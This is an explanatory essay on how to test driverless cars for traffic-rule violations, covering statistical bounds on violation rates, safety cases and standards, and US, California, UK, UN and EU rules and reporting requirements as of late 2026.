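Regression tests check whether an update has broken something that used to work. The most common kind reruns every scene in which an earlier version failed. Developers should run these tests, but passing them only shows that known faults haven't returned. A fresh random sample gives a bound on the new version's failure rate without relying on the old version's results, but it takes as much testing as the original.

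Comparing the two versions can save part of the old evidence. Suppose version 3.1 yielded at 3,000 occupied crossings on real roads, and the developer releases version 3.2. The new violation rate can't be higher than

violation rate of 3.1 + share of crossings where 3.2 fails and 3.1 would not

The road record gives a bound on the first term. For the second, the developer runs both versions in simulation on recordings of the 3,000 crossings and counts those where their driving differs noticeably. If there are none, and each term is allowed a 2.5 per cent chance of error, both bounds are 3.7 ÷ 3,000, or 0.12 per cent, so the violation rate of version 3.2 is below 0.25 per cent. This bound is weaker than the 0.1 per cent for version 3.1, but it requires no new driving. It also relies less on the simulator, which only has to show when the two versions behave differently, not predict whether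 the car will yield.

In practice a retrained network will drive differently at some crossings, and the developer then has to test those more closely, on a track if necessary. The developer should compare each new version with version 3.1, which has the road record, not with the version just before it. If each of ten successive updates is compared only with the one before, the errors add up and the bound rises to about 2 per cent.

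California law already requires new evidence for some changes. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that wants to change certain operating parameters of its driverless-car permit must submit an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, drive at least 25,000 test miles across the intended operating conditions. It must also certify that it will update the software by the date any change in traffic law takes effect.

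### Safety cases and standards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. For the claim that a car fails to yield at fewer than 1 in 10,000 occupied crossings in a particular city, the smaller claims might be these:

- The written rule matches the law. A lawyer's review supports this.
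- The car detects people on and near crossings. Tests of the detector on labelled recordings support this, including recordings made at night and in rain.
- The policy yields to people the car has detected. The closed-loop result of zero violations belongs here, with its bound.
- The company will notice if any of this stops being true. Its monitoring of the fleet supports this.

Setting out the argument makes its gaps easier to find. For example, if the closed-loop test gave the policy the exact position of every pedestrian, the result supports the third claim but not the second.

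UL 4600, which the US standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, covers safety cases for autonomous products. It lists topics that a safety case must address and common mistakes to avoid, but it sets no maximum violation rate, so a company could follow it and still choose a weak target.

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning dangers that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a detector may work as designed but miss a pedestrian in low sun. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Testing a list of scenarios reduces the known hazards. Finding unknown hazards requires searches, varied random driving and monitoring after release, because zero violations on the developer's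 own list is almost no evidence about them.

A safety case's main weakness is that the company making the claim also writes the argument and selects the evidence, so someone independent has to try to refute it. California now requires a safety case for a deployment permit, and the DMV may consult outside experts when reviewing it. The legal blog Inside Global Tech contrasts this requirement with the voluntary self-assessments that NHTSA has encouraged for nearly a decade, which tend to be high-level and don't need NHTSA's approval. Some commenters objected that California's draft went further than the definition in UL 4600, but the DMV rejected the objection.

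### What the law requires in late 2026

US federal law requires companies to report crashes, not traffic violations. Under the current order, described in NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash in which a driverless car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or which leads to a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a tow-away. It must report many of the less serious crashes monthly. Only a physical impact counts as a crash, so a car that drives past a school bus and narrowly misses a child doesn't have to appear in these reports.

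In response to public comments, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also declined to collect total mileage because it uses the reports to spot defects early, not to compare companies, and it can request mileage when it investigates. It rejected independent verification of the reports for now, partly because checking would delay them. These choices are reasonable for finding defects quickly, but nobody can calculate a violation rate from the resulting federal data. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

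Automated driving has no national performance standard yet either. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million research partnership to gather data for one, according to the law firm Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

California goes further and requires a company to certify that its system is designed to obey the state's traffic law and local ordinances, except when breaking a rule is necessary to make people safer. The certification covers the design and doesn't set a maximum number of violations. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the company must also complete 50,000 test miles at each stage of testing for ordinary cars. This mileage can be much stronger evidence for one critical rule than for another. Suppose a car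 meets an occupied crossing every 10 miles and a stopped school bus every 1,000 miles, and never breaks the rule for either. Its 50,000 miles include 5,000 crossings, which give an upper bound of 0.06 per cent on the violation rate, but only 50 school buses, which give a bound of 5.8 per cent.

Since 1 July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a company a notice of noncompliance when they see its driverless car apparently break a traffic rule. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the company 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent because the car's driving could have injured someone. A company that fails to do so may lose its permit.

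A record of no notices would have the same weakness as Waymo's record of no citations, because both depend on an officer seeing the violation. The DMV also relies on companies to forward the notices. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the rules set no specific penalty for a notice. Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* reports that many places elsewhere in the United States allow driverless cars but still have no clear way to cite them for moving violations.

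California now requires companies to report miles travelled, which makes its other figures more useful. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the state's 572 autonomous vehicle crashes this year, up to 19 November. Without each company's mileage, these figures don't show whether Waymo's cars crash more often than others or are just more numerous. The new rules also let the DMV limit where, when and in what numbers a company's cars may drive. It imposed such a limit in November, when it banned Waymo's cars from freeways over a specific failure but let the rest of the service continue.

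In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to travel safely and legally. It defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so Parliament has accepted that the infraction rate won't be zero. Withholding safety information from the government or falsifying it can be an offence. The Act is law, but the authorisation scheme needs further regulations. The government announced in June 2025 that it planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

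The first UN regulation on fully driverless systems isn't in force yet. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the text on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that would apply it six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. Minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs describe the rules as relying more on a safety case, the company's safety management and reports from the road than on strict tests with a pass mark. The UN has also prepared a parallel text for countries, such as the United States, that aren't party to the agreement behind this regulation.

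The European Union's own rules, set in 2022 by Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require fully automated vehicles to follow the traffic rules of the country where they drive and manufacturers to report safety-relevant events to the authorities. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed changes to the UN rules in October 2026, including longer reporting templates, measures meant to give early warning of safety problems, and rules on which data stay confidential.

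None of these laws requires a company to publish how often its cars were in a situation where a critical rule applied and how often they broke it.

### Developers' objections

Counting encounters should take less work per event than reporting crashes, because software can do it from logs that the company already keeps. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes about two hours, which adds up to 19,208 hours a year across 110 companies, or about 175 hours per company. Human review takes longer, but watching 300 encounters for two minutes each takes only ten hours. Developers may still object to the total burden, and NHTSA took that objection seriously when it refused to add near misses to its reports. Staged tests on a track are expensive, but a university team that can't afford them can still publish its exposure and make a smaller claim.

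Secrecy is a stronger objection. Detailed logs can reveal how a system works, and they show the faces and movements of people who never agreed to take part. Those are good reasons to let auditors see the logs under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing them, but they don't justify hiding the number of encounters, the number of violations or the checker's error rate. The number of encounters might tell competitors something about the size of a fleet, but publishing it a few months late would remove most of its commercial value. NHTSA already does something similar with crash data, limiting what companies can call confidential and publishing the rest every month.

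The third objection is that developers will train on any test that becomes public, after which a zero means little. This is true of a fixed list of scenes, and it is the reason for keeping some hidden. But readers can't judge whether hidden scenes were hard or realistic. The testing body can solve much of this by publishing each hidden set after its last use and replacing it with new scenes made by the same method.

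Comparing results on published and new scenes can help show whether a policy has learned the test. Suppose a policy has no violations in 300 published scenes and 9 in 300 new ones. If both sets were equally hard for it, the chance of all nine violations falling in the new set would be 1 in 512. The developer has probably trained on the published scenes or very similar ones, so the rate to report is the one from the new scenes.
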